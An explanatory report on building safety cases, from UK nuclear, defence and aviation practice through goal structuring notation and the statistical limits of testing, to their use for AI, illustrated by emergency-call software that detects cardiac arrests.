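# Building safety cases for AI systems from trustworthiness principles, including fairness and societal well-being

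## Safety cases in nuclear engineering and aviation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case and is responsible for it, and a regulator or customer judges whether it is sound. In the United Kingdom, some form of this arrangement has applied to nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and researchers have recently tried to apply it to artificial intelligence. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security or fairness, so a safety case is one type of assurance case.

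### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example that nuclear fuel keeps its fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) sealed in during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim. Here it would include engineering calculations, experimental results, reports that validate the computer codes, and records from operating reactors. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It has to cover, for instance, why an experiment on a few fuel rods is relevant to the thousands in a reactor core. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

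A safety case for software has the same parts. For example, a speech-recognition tool (the emergency-call system, from here on) might monitor emergency calls and alert the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. Its developer might claim that the tool detects most cardiac arrests among calls to a particular dispatch centre. A test on recorded calls would be evidence. In the argument, the developer would have to show that the recordings resemble the centre's real calls in language, line quality and the state of the caller.

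Support of this kind is defeasible. It gives good reason to believe the claim, but new facts can overturn it. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat this as a feature of assurance cases in general. The computer scientist Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that full assurance would require thinking of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong in it. Those possibilities may be endless, and the time and money to explore them are limited. Most steps in a case are therefore inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion likely without proving it. Suppose the emergency-call system passes its test, and the dispatch centre then takes over a neighbouring district where many callers speak another dialect. The test result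 is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056, defines counter-evidence as evidence with the potential to refute a specific safety claim. It can come from accidents, engineering work or changes in the operating environment. Contractors must carry out engineering activities capable of detecting counter-evidence. They must also supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument.

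### Prescriptive rules and goal-based regulation

A safety case makes most sense as a response to goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets the outcome and the operator must argue that the system achieves it. Under prescriptive rules, the operator shows safety by showing compliance with specific requirements, such as which valve to fit, which test to run or which process to follow.

Under the prescriptive approach to safety, investigators studied accidents, authorities published practices that would have prevented them, and assurance meant documenting that everyone had followed those practices. Rushby grants that this works well where people apply it diligently, as with building codes. But rules drawn from past failures do little to help people anticipate new kinds of failure, which matters more as systems grow more complex and less like their predecessors.

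Goal-based regulation also shifts more of the thinking to the operator, which has to identify the risks and explain how it controls them because it knows the equipment and how staff really use it. In NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, a consultant at the security firm argues that this does not loosen the rules, as is commonly thought. Regulators who once accepted completed checklists now want to see the reasoning as well, which is more work for both sides. The consultant also warns that companies may quietly define for themselves what counts as safe enough, and that a regulator without enough skilled staff will struggle to stop them.

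In practice the two styles mix. A defence contractor who writes a safety case must still show compliance with the relevant laws, regulations and codes. Where risks are already low and nobody bears an unusually high share of them, the Ministry of Defence's standard allows the contractor to base much of the safety argument on adherence to established good practice.

### How the method spread in the United Kingdom

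The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 is the legal basis for British nuclear safety cases. Operators hold site licences under the Act, with conditions attached. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, most of these conditions set goals and leave the detailed arrangements to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the site. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Conditions 14 and 15 require arrangements for producing safety cases and reviewing them periodically.

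Sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set a similar goal for employers in general, who must protect their employees and other people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually express this duty as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. To apply it, they weigh a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. Under the Ministry of Defence's standard, an organisation must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. For a risk that is tolerable only if ALARP, it adopts good practice and adds further measures until it can show that the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The organisation has to argue that it has reached this point, because the answer depends on the plant and the available alternatives, and a list of approved equipment can't settle it in advance.

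Accidents prompted other industries to adopt safety cases. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to their formal adoption offshore, as Porter and colleagues recount. The railways moved from prescriptive rules to safety cases in the 1990s. Cullen later also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and said there that a safety-case regime should "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks".

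Defence adopted the goal-based form somewhat later. An interim version of Defence Standard 00-56 (the older numbering) dates from 1991 and a second issue from 1996. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the third issue, released in January 2005, moved away from mandated processes towards safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence, a change Hamilton thought added flexibility. Later issues kept this approach. The eighth, released in October 2023, changed every "should" to "shall" so that contractors could not treat a requirement as advice.

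### What a nuclear safety case contains, and who judges it

A nuclear safety case usually has three levels of documents. The top level is an overall safety report, which a reader should be able to follow without the rest. It describes the facility, sets out the main claims and arguments, and summarises the hazards, the safety measures and the remaining risk. The second level consists of reports on particular facilities or activities, and the third contains the analyses, test data, maintenance records and training records that serve as evidence.

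ONR divides the typical contents of a safety case into inputs, the demonstration of safety, and outputs. The inputs include the company's safety policy and the engineering standards it applies. The demonstration identifies what could go wrong, how likely each fault is and how bad its consequences would be. It then identifies the safety functions needed in response, shows that people and equipment can deliver them, and argues that the risks are ALARP. The outputs are instructions for running the plant, such as operating limits, maintenance and testing schedules, training requirements and emergency plans. The plant's safety depends on these instructions because, for example, a claim that a pump will start on demand holds only while staff keep testing the pump.

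ONR expects the writers of a safety case to identify areas of optimism and uncertainty, show how they have allowed for them, and explain what they will do about any significant issue still open. It also warns against combining so many pessimistic assumptions that the analysis no longer describes the plant.

The scope and depth of a safety case change over the facility's life. At the early design stage, the case consists largely of claims and intentions. By the time the plant operates, ONR expects fully developed arguments and evidence, including a demonstration that hazards will be under control before they arise. A full review normally takes place at least every ten years.

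The dutyholder owns the safety case and remains legally responsible for it even when outside specialists do much of the work. ONR's inspectors judge whether the case is adequate, mainly by asking whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. They may not insist on any particular notation or terminology. The regulator therefore does not certify the plant against a template, and the quality of the outcome depends a good deal on the competence of both the dutyholder and the inspectors.

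This system's weakness is excessive paperwork. An independent taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister called for a fundamental reset of how the nuclear industry develops safety cases, and ONR responded by merging two older guides into the simpler one described here. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) states that the regulator wants safety cases to return to being practical documents that operators use to run their sites, rather than documents written mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. ONR set this aim after six decades of licensing, and it is relevant to anyone who borrows the method.

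### Aviation: two different systems

Some parts of aviation rely on safety cases, and they are compulsory in British military aviation. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which the government set up after a review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, requires one for every air system on the UK Military Aircraft Register or destined for it, apart from certain lower-risk categories of drone. The MAA's *Air System Safety Cases* requires each case to show both that the system is safe to operate and that its crews and maintainers are operating it safely. Each case has one owner at a time. A senior official owns it while the aircraft is in development, and the person accountable for flying the aircraft takes over before any in-service flight puts lives at risk. The owner must formally review the case at least every twelve months.

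The MAA also gives the argument priority over the evidence. According to its guidance, people often collect evidence carefully but don't explain how it connects to the claim. Air traffic management also uses safety cases, and the MAA has a separate article on safety cases for the equipment that military controllers use.

Developers certify civil aircraft software mainly against DO-178C, a guidance document of December 2011 that lists objectives for planning, writing and checking software, including 71 for the most critical software. Holloway notes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with the previous edition had been the primary route to regulatory approval for about two decades. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every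 objective for the software's assigned level. The circular describes an acceptable means of compliance and allows others. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the parallel document from Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, requires an alternative to give an equivalent level of software safety and win the agency's approval.

Many of DO-178C's objectives specify what developers must accomplish rather than how, but the document does not state why meeting the objectives should be enough. Rushby reconstructs this implicit assurance case for the part that deals with high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. He suggests that this part is meant to support the claim that the high-level requirements correctly represent those of the larger aircraft system. Two objectives support the claim directly: one requires that nothing is missing or wrong, and the other that nothing extraneous has been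 added. Rushby reads some of the other five objectives as grounds for confidence in the first two. For example, if the requirements are verifiable, reviewers are more likely to have checked them properly.

The prescriptive route has a good record in aviation. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software. They had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented, but this problem is outside the scope of DO-178C, whose objectives concern whether software meets its requirements. A good record supports continuing to build similar systems in similar ways. It is much weaker support for a new kind of system, and this is where Rushby sees the case for explicit arguments.

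### Why people wanted the method for AI

AI is a new kind of system in this sense. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers train a modern model and then discover what it can do, rather than building it line by line from a specification. Its behaviour changes with the wording of a request and with further training, and a supplier may update the model without telling the organisation that relies on it. Regulators also lack a long record of accidents and remedies from which to compile reliable rules.

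Ethical concerns gave people a second motive for building assurance cases. Public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of principles for AI between 2014 and 2019. Porter and colleagues found that much of the governmental writing was abstract and gave no clear way to put it into practice, and that the available tools tended to handle each ethical concern separately. An assurance case offered a way to combine dataset audits, impact assessments and test results in one argument that outsiders could read and dispute. The EU's 2020 Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (the EU checklist) groups its questions under seven requirements, which cover human control over the system, its robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

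Safety cases are attractive for AI but harder to apply to it, because a classical case assumes a stable design whose faults engineers can list. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that with machine learning it may be impossible to trace a safety requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it, and it asks contractors for alternative arguments in such cases. Those arguments rely heavily on testing.

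A measure is a defined procedure that gives a property a value; much of the literature calls it a metric. For the emergency-call system, one measure would be to take a month's calls that hospital records later confirmed as cardiac arrests and compute the share on which the software raised an alert. A threshold is the value of a measure at which the people judging the case accept the claim, such as 90 per cent. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody measures directly. The most important question about an alert is whether it helps more patients survive, but a dispatch centre that cannot follow patients into hospital might instead record how quickly dispatchers recognise an arrest and treat a faster time as a sign of better survival.

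Nuclear engineers can base part of a safety case on an established measure and threshold, because radiation dose has agreed units and legal limits. Even when the dose is under the limit, the operator must still argue that it is as low as reasonably practicable. Fairness and societal well-being have no comparable unit, so developers who make claims about them often have to use proxies.

A safety case that relies on a proxy measure must also argue that the proxy tracks safety, because a poor one can mislead a whole industry. Developers of driverless cars in California file reports on how often a human had to take over from the software, and some firms have advertised the thousands of miles their cars travel between takeovers. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, whose criticism the NCC Group consultant endorses, considers this figure almost meaningless. It depends on how aggressively a company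 tests and which takeovers it counts, so a firm can improve its figure by choosing easier roads without making the car safer.

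## How goal structuring notation connects a claim to evidence

Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a diagram language that shows which evidence supports which claim in a safety case. These connections can be hard to trace in a long safety case written as prose. Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains its definition. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the third version and was still current in July 2026.

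### Six elements and two links

A GSN diagram consists of labelled shapes joined by arrows. There are six basic shapes, shown here with examples for the emergency-call system.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system raises an alert for at least 90 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals beneath support the goal above | Argument over each language that callers speak |
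| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Results of the test on recorded calls |
| Context | Rounded box | The system, setting or definition to which a claim is tied | The dispatch centre's district |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author relies on without supporting it | Hospital records identify every cardiac arrest correctly |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Earlier tests found that accuracy varied by language |

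A goal makes a claim that can be true or false, so it has to be a sentence with a subject and a verb. A solution makes no claim, so a noun phrase is enough. SCSC compares a strategy to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working, such as "divide both sides by y". The note helps readers check the step, but the reasoning is in the equations. Likewise, an author should be able to delete every strategy from a diagram without breaking the argument.

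Two kinds of arrow join the shapes. SupportedBy, with a solid head, runs from a goal down to the other goals, strategy or solution that support it. InContextOf, with a hollow head, runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. An author who draws SupportedBy arrows from one goal to two others asserts that the two lower goals, if both are true, are together enough to establish the upper one. The arrows may never form a loop, since a goal would then support itself, but one item of evidence can support several goals.

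A context or assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to. For instance, if the top-level claim concerns one dispatch centre, so does every goal below it, and an author who cites a test from another centre has to argue that the result also applies to this one. A justification applies only to its own element. A hollow diamond beneath a goal's rectangle marks the goal as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not yet supported it.

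Using the notation does not make an argument sound. SCSC points out that it only documents what an author asserts, and a neat diagram can give false comfort. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the Nimrod loss, complained in 2009 of GSN charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves.

### The factory press, from the top down

SCSC teaches the method with an invented example, an automated press at a factory called the CCC Whatford Plant. The safety case for the press follows a six-step, top-down process that Tim Kelly set out in his doctoral thesis at York.

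Step 1 is to state the top-level claim, "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". An author who starts with a narrower claim, such as one about the machine's guards, skips the reasoning that explains why the guards matter.

In step 2, the author establishes what the claim is about. Three context elements refer the reader to the design of the press, the way staff operate it, and the plant. The author doesn't define "acceptably safe". SCSC considers this legitimate at the top of a case, because the argument beneath is meant to define "safe". By the end of the example, "acceptably safe" means roughly that the factory has dealt with every hazard on a list and complied with certain standards and regulations. The drawback is that two companies can put the same sentence at the top of their cases and mean quite different things by it, and a reader finds out only by reading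 each argument. Lower in the structure, if a goal contains a vague word like "effective", "normal" or "timely", the author should attach a context that defines it in verifiable terms.

Step 3 is to choose a strategy. The author asks what would convince a reader and looks for smaller claims that are easier to support. One common approach is to divide a claim into a separate goal for each subsystem. Another is to restate a general requirement for the particular machine, so that "defence in depth" becomes a claim that three independent protection systems will shut it down. The safety case for the press needs two strategies. One is to address all identified operating hazards. The other is to argue that the press complies with all applicable safety standards and regulations, which makes prescriptive rules one branch of a goal-based case.

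In Step 4, the author adds context to the strategies. A reader can't tell what "all identified operating hazards" covers until the author attaches the list, and the same is true of the applicable standards. The author can also record assumptions at this step. The press example has none, which leaves a gap because the strategy covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. Elsewhere in the standard, a similar strategy carries the assumption that the engineers have identified every credible hazard. A careful author would add that assumption here or, better, argue that it holds.

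Step 5 turns each strategy into new goals. The hazard list yields three goals, one for each hazard: the press's plunger could trap an operator's hands, the drive machinery could trap the hands, and the drive machinery could trap the upper body. Each goal is a claim that the factory has sufficiently mitigated the hazard. The compliance strategy yields three more goals, one each for British work-equipment regulations, the UK law that implements the European Machinery Directive, and IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. The author then returns to step 1 with each new goal.

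Two goals support the claim about hands in the drive machinery. One is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and the other is that the press will halt safely if anyone tampers with the cage. A further goal, that the design provides adequate protection features, supports the cage goal. Step 6 is to attach evidence to this further goal, in this case an inspection report, which completes the branch. The tampering goal still needs more argument. Claims at the same level often need different amounts of support.

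The final link in this example is weaker than it looks because "adequate protection features" is vague. SCSC advises that the goal directly above a solution should state unambiguously what the evidence shows. An inspector's report would more likely show that the cage was in place and undamaged on the day of the visit. An author who wrote that as the lowest goal would see that the case also needs a reason to expect the cage to stay that way, such as a maintenance schedule.

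Solutions should also be precise. SCSC prefers citing the relevant section of a report to citing the whole document. If several items of evidence support one goal, an extra layer of goals, one per item, shows readers what each contributes. If the evidence for a low-level goal is missing, the author has to weaken that goal and perhaps the goals above it.

### Working up from existing evidence

In many projects, engineers have already run tests and analyses for their own purposes when somebody asks for an assurance case or an old case needs updating. The author can then start with this evidence and build upwards. SCSC adapts Kelly's method into seven steps for this purpose, but recommends them only to people experienced with GSN, because it takes skill to see which small claims will combine into a useful larger one.

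SCSC's example begins with a fault tree analysis, which maps the combinations of failures that could lead to a hazard. The author enters the analysis as a solution and asks exactly what it shows. Its conclusions support a goal about the rate at which the hazard occurs, 1 in 100,000 per hour. Its introduction supports another goal, that the engineers carried out the analysis to a company standard. Together these two goals support a higher goal, that the system meets its failure-rate requirement for the hazard. The author then adds a strategy, which explains that the step combines evidence about the product and the process, and a context, which refers to the requirement.

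Next, the author works back down from the new goal to check whether its support is sufficient. In the example, the author might find that nobody has shown that the analysts are competent, or that nobody has ruled out a common cause that could trigger several failures at once. Finally, the author joins the completed piece to the rest of the case, under a top-level claim that has usually been set already.

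An author who works upwards from the available evidence may stretch it to fit the claim at the top. Suppose the developer of the emergency-call system already has a good score on a public speech-recognition benchmark. The score directly supports a goal that the software transcribes the benchmark's recordings with a certain accuracy. The argument needs several more goals to connect this to a claim about recognising cardiac arrests in calls from frightened people on poor telephone lines. Checking back down from the top claim gives the author a chance to notice that those goals are missing.

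### Claims, arguments and evidence as a notation

GSN's main rival is claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), a notation from the safety consultancy Adelard. The claims, arguments and evidence listed in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* correspond closely to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions. GSN is more popular, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), but CAE's diagrams are simpler. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues chose CAE for that reason in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), where they argued that an AI model could not give dangerous help to cyberattackers. They relied mainly on two types of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as performance on a set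 of test tasks in place of performance in the real world. Substitution works only if the tasks are representative, and Goemans and colleagues recorded this condition as a side-claim attached to the argument. A GSN author might record it as an assumption, which by definition has no support. A side-claim is better because it prompts the author to provide evidence, and a GSN author can get the same benefit by writing the condition as a goal.

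### Closing an argument with numbers

When a goal contains a number, arithmetic can help to decide whether the evidence is enough. Suppose the emergency-call software recognises a possible cardiac arrest and sends an alert to the dispatcher's screen. The developer claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these alerts fail to arrive, and can calculate how many test alerts in a row must arrive to support this claim.

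Let p be the probability that a single alert fails. If p is the same every time and the alerts are independent of one another, the probability that n alerts all arrive is (1 − p)^n. Now suppose that the developer's claim is false and p is 1 in 1,000 or worse. The chance of a perfect run is then at most 0.999^n. The developer chooses n so that this chance is no more than 1 per cent:

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603

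After 4,603 alerts without a failure, the developer can make the claim with 99 per cent confidence. This means that software which missed the target would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of passing the test. A test planned from the start to tolerate one failure would need about 6,600 alerts. A centre with three suspected arrests a day would need more than four years of live operation to reach even 4,603 alerts, so the developer would have to generate test alerts.

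When p is small, the rule simplifies to about 4.6/p tests for 99 per cent confidence and 3/p for 95 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers for software that runs continuously, with hours of operation in place of tests.

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free running for 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free running for 99 per cent confidence |
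|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,200 years) |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

In the GSN diagram, the log of test alerts would be the solution and the numerical claim would be the goal above it. The diagram should also include the calculation's conditions. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the trials must fit the mathematical model, the testers must detect every failure, and future inputs must have the same distribution as the test inputs. They insist on identical distributions because a small difference can be disastrous. For example, some software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular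 combination of inputs. If the supplier's operating records never include that combination, a customer whose data occasionally contain it will see failures despite the supplier's excellent record.

Engineers can also be wrong about what their software depends on. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer assured the assessors that the software did not use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

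This arithmetic works for delivering alerts, where a run with no failures is a realistic aim, but not for recognizing cardiac arrests. The software will certainly miss some arrests, so the developer has to estimate what share it catches.

### Where testing runs out

No practical test could come close to showing that a system meets the most demanding safety targets. Civil aviation's best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating the target with 99 per cent confidence would take the 4.6 billion failure-free hours given in the table.

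Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be in software after watching it run without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion, they calculate that after a failure-free period t₀, the probability of a further failure-free period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. Anyone who wants greater confidence from a shorter test must have had strong grounds for it before the test.

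The other classic treatment of this limit, also from 1993, is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the rate at which bugs become rarer as testers fix them, and applied such a model to data from six experimental programs. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed before each program met the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

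Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. They warn that this estimate is optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. The developer of the emergency-call system could still save some time by replaying recorded calls on many computers at once.

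Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle, which testers use to decide whether each output is correct. For recorded emergency calls, the oracle might be hospital records. If these are wrong about 1 call in 100, testing on more calls can't support a claim that the software errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000.

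Engineers therefore add evidence about the design and about the process that produced it. They keep safety functions simple and separate from everything else, change trusted designs in small steps, follow methods with a good history, and sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. These are good reasons for confidence, but they too have limits. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects and an observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only about 92 per cent after ten successes. A proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good process with a long failure-free test raises confidence, though not dramatically.

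Civil aviation guidance sets no numerical failure rate for software and relies on development objectives instead. Littlewood and Strigini criticized regulators for requiring a very low probability of failure, conceding that nobody can prove it, and then certifying the software by another, insufficient method. They also argued that even if engineers achieved such reliability, nobody would know until the product had been in service for a very long time, so aviation's good record since then, which Rushby reported, doesn't refute them.

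A 1991 draft of British nuclear guidance did not allow a safety analysis to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety mechanism, and engineers could not simply multiply the two failure probabilities. Experiments had shown that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle.

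So even in aviation and nuclear power, part of the case rests on judgement about design and process. People still disagree about how much weight that evidence deserves. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that engineers who worked with the standard still could not agree on how reliable a system was if its developers had followed the recommended practices. Some practitioners whom they respect refuse to assign any probabilities to design faults because they think doing so invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it leads to fewer accidents, and that this is a claim about probability. They also deny having set a universal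 numerical limit. What an author can claim depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required.

### Recording confidence and defeaters

An author needs to show how far readers should trust the steps that arithmetic can't settle. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes confidence in a conclusion as depending on confidence in each of its premises and on the validity of the inference that connects them. A GSN author who draws a SupportedBy arrow only asserts that the inference is valid. To defend it, the author can add an assurance claim point, a small solid square on the arrow with a label that refers the reader to a confidence argument. This argument is separate from the main safety argument and explains why readers should trust that step.

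A square on a document concerns whether the document is trustworthy, while one on the arrow leading to it concerns whether the document is appropriate for this use. SCSC illustrates the difference with an insulin pump whose safety case refers to the pump's design documentation. The documentation might be untrustworthy because someone used the wrong version or the word processor corrupted it. The confidence argument is that nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and that tests on the finished pump would reveal an error anyway. Or the documentation might be accurate but inappropriate because a patient has altered the pump. The confidence argument is then that nobody has reported patients doing this, and that the pump's internal checks would probably detect it and raise an alarm. In both cases the author looks for counter-evidence and then considers how much the doubt would weaken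 the safety argument if it proved justified.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence may fail. Version 3 of the standard introduced a dashed arrow called Challenges, which runs from the defeater to its target. The target can be any element or any other arrow. The defeater may be a solution that cites counter-evidence, or a goal that needs its own argument and evidence before the challenge is complete. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross on the target. Someone may then challenge the defeater, and if that second challenge succeeds, the original target is no longer defeated.

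A defeater can easily be attached to the wrong part of an argument. In the earlier example, the dispatch centre takes over a district with another dialect. The test report is still accurate, so putting a cross on it would be a mistake. The defeater belongs on the arrow between the report and the claim about the centre's calls. It might be a goal such as "The test recordings do not represent callers in the new district". The developer could respond by testing the software on calls from that district. If it performed just as well there, the new result would defeat the challenge; otherwise the cross would stay on the arrow and the claim would lose its support.

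No formula determines how much of the argument a successful defeater undermines. If evidence about the product, the process and past use all supports one goal, and a defeater removes the evidence from past use, the goal may still hold with weaker support. But if three supporting goals each cover one hazard from a complete list, losing any one of them leaves a hazard unaddressed. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement and suggests that authors explain their reasoning in text beside the diagram. An unanswered defeater can stay in the finished case as a doubt that the people responsible have seen and accepted.

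## Choosing the top-level claim and the system it covers

Whoever writes a safety case has to decide what the system includes before claiming anything about it, because a claim can be true of software but false of the service that uses it. For instance, emergency-call software may detect a cardiac arrest correctly but make no difference if the dispatcher ignores the alert.

### From a caller's voice to an alert

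The emergency-call system has a real counterpart, which the Danish company Corti developed and Copenhagen's emergency service has used on calls to 112, the European emergency number. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops beating and the patient loses consciousness, so the caller is always a bystander. The dispatcher must decide from the bystander's answers whether to give instructions for chest compressions. Each minute's delay before a defibrillator shock cuts the chance of survival by about 10 per cent, and dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests.

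*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes two modules in the software. One processes the language of the call, and the other recognises patterns that suggest a cardiac arrest. Corti trained the system on labelled past calls and must train the language module separately for each language and dialect. By 2022 it had done so for American English, Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was testing British English.

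*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a call in Copenhagen. The software analyses the dispatcher's questions and the caller's answers, and displays an alert if it detects a likely cardiac arrest. Under the centre's protocol, the dispatcher must then ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. They may then ask more questions, tell the caller to start compressions while the ambulance is on its way, or dismiss the alert as false. The dispatcher is in charge and responsible throughout.

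The software in Copenhagen never suggested questions, but the product that Sujan and colleagues describe for use in Wales also had an interface that guided the dispatcher through the interview. This guidance could change how dispatchers work even on calls that produce no alert, so the safety case has to specify exactly which version and functions it covers.

### The ASSIST project in Wales

The Welsh Ambulance Service wanted to adopt the software but could not assume that results from Copenhagen would hold in Wales. Much of the country is rural, with long ambulance journeys, while the earlier studies came from densely populated cities. Welsh English differs from other forms of English, and some callers speak Welsh. Few people report cardiac arrests in Welsh, so there is little data for training or testing. Sujan and colleagues expected the developer to argue, with evidence, that the software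 could handle these calls.

The ambulance service joined Corti and a group of safety researchers in a two-year project called ASSIST. They planned to interview 15 to 20 ambulance staff and to write a clinical safety case, which NHS standards require for health information technology. The team would start from the hazards in the clinical service, turn them into safety requirements, and work out what those requirements meant for the model and the dispatcher's screen. It would then test the system in a simulated call centre, measuring dispatchers' workload and how long they took to recognise a cardiac arrest and to act on it.

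Negotiating access to data took most of the two years, as Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023) recount in *Information governance as a socio-technical process*. The service already recorded its emergency calls, but a voice can identify someone even without a name or address. The team decided against asking callers for consent because the request might cause psychological harm. Patients implicitly consent to data sharing for their own treatment, but testing software doesn't count as treatment. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had met the same objection after it gave Google DeepMind 1.6 million patient records to test a kidney-disease app.

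One possible solution was to install Corti's software on the ambulance service's computers and let Corti's engineers work there. Corti had doubts about running a local copy cut off from its own development platform. Rees and colleagues also saw a risk that this would shift the burden of safety assurance from the developer to the ambulance service, and neither had experience of this work.

The team finished studying the working environment and defined safety requirements for the clinical service. But the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* describes the safety argument only as started. The ambulance service had not yet deployed the software when the project's results appeared in the University of York's *More than research*.

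### Drawing the boundary around the service

The simplest boundary would include only the model, but a claim about the model could be well supported even if the service did not improve. The developer could measure how many cardiac arrests the software detects in recorded calls and leave everything else to the customer. This would miss the most important finding from Copenhagen. The software alone detected more arrests than dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial, dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't.

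Some hazards appear only when dispatchers use the software, so a test on recordings would miss them. Dispatchers may come to rely on the alerts and assume that a patient's heart is beating when no alert appears. They may also get less practice at recognising cardiac arrests unaided, which would matter if the software failed. A false alert takes up a dispatcher's time, and on a busy night another caller may have to wait.

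Safety controls can also sit outside the model. For example, the rule that dispatchers must ask again about consciousness and breathing gives them a chance to catch a false alert before anyone starts compressions. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from drones, where a separate monitor can block sudden changes of direction requested by an AI component. The monitor lowers the risk of a collision and may allow less demanding requirements for the AI. An author who leaves such controls out of the case could demand more of the model than safety requires, or assume a safeguard that staff don't apply.

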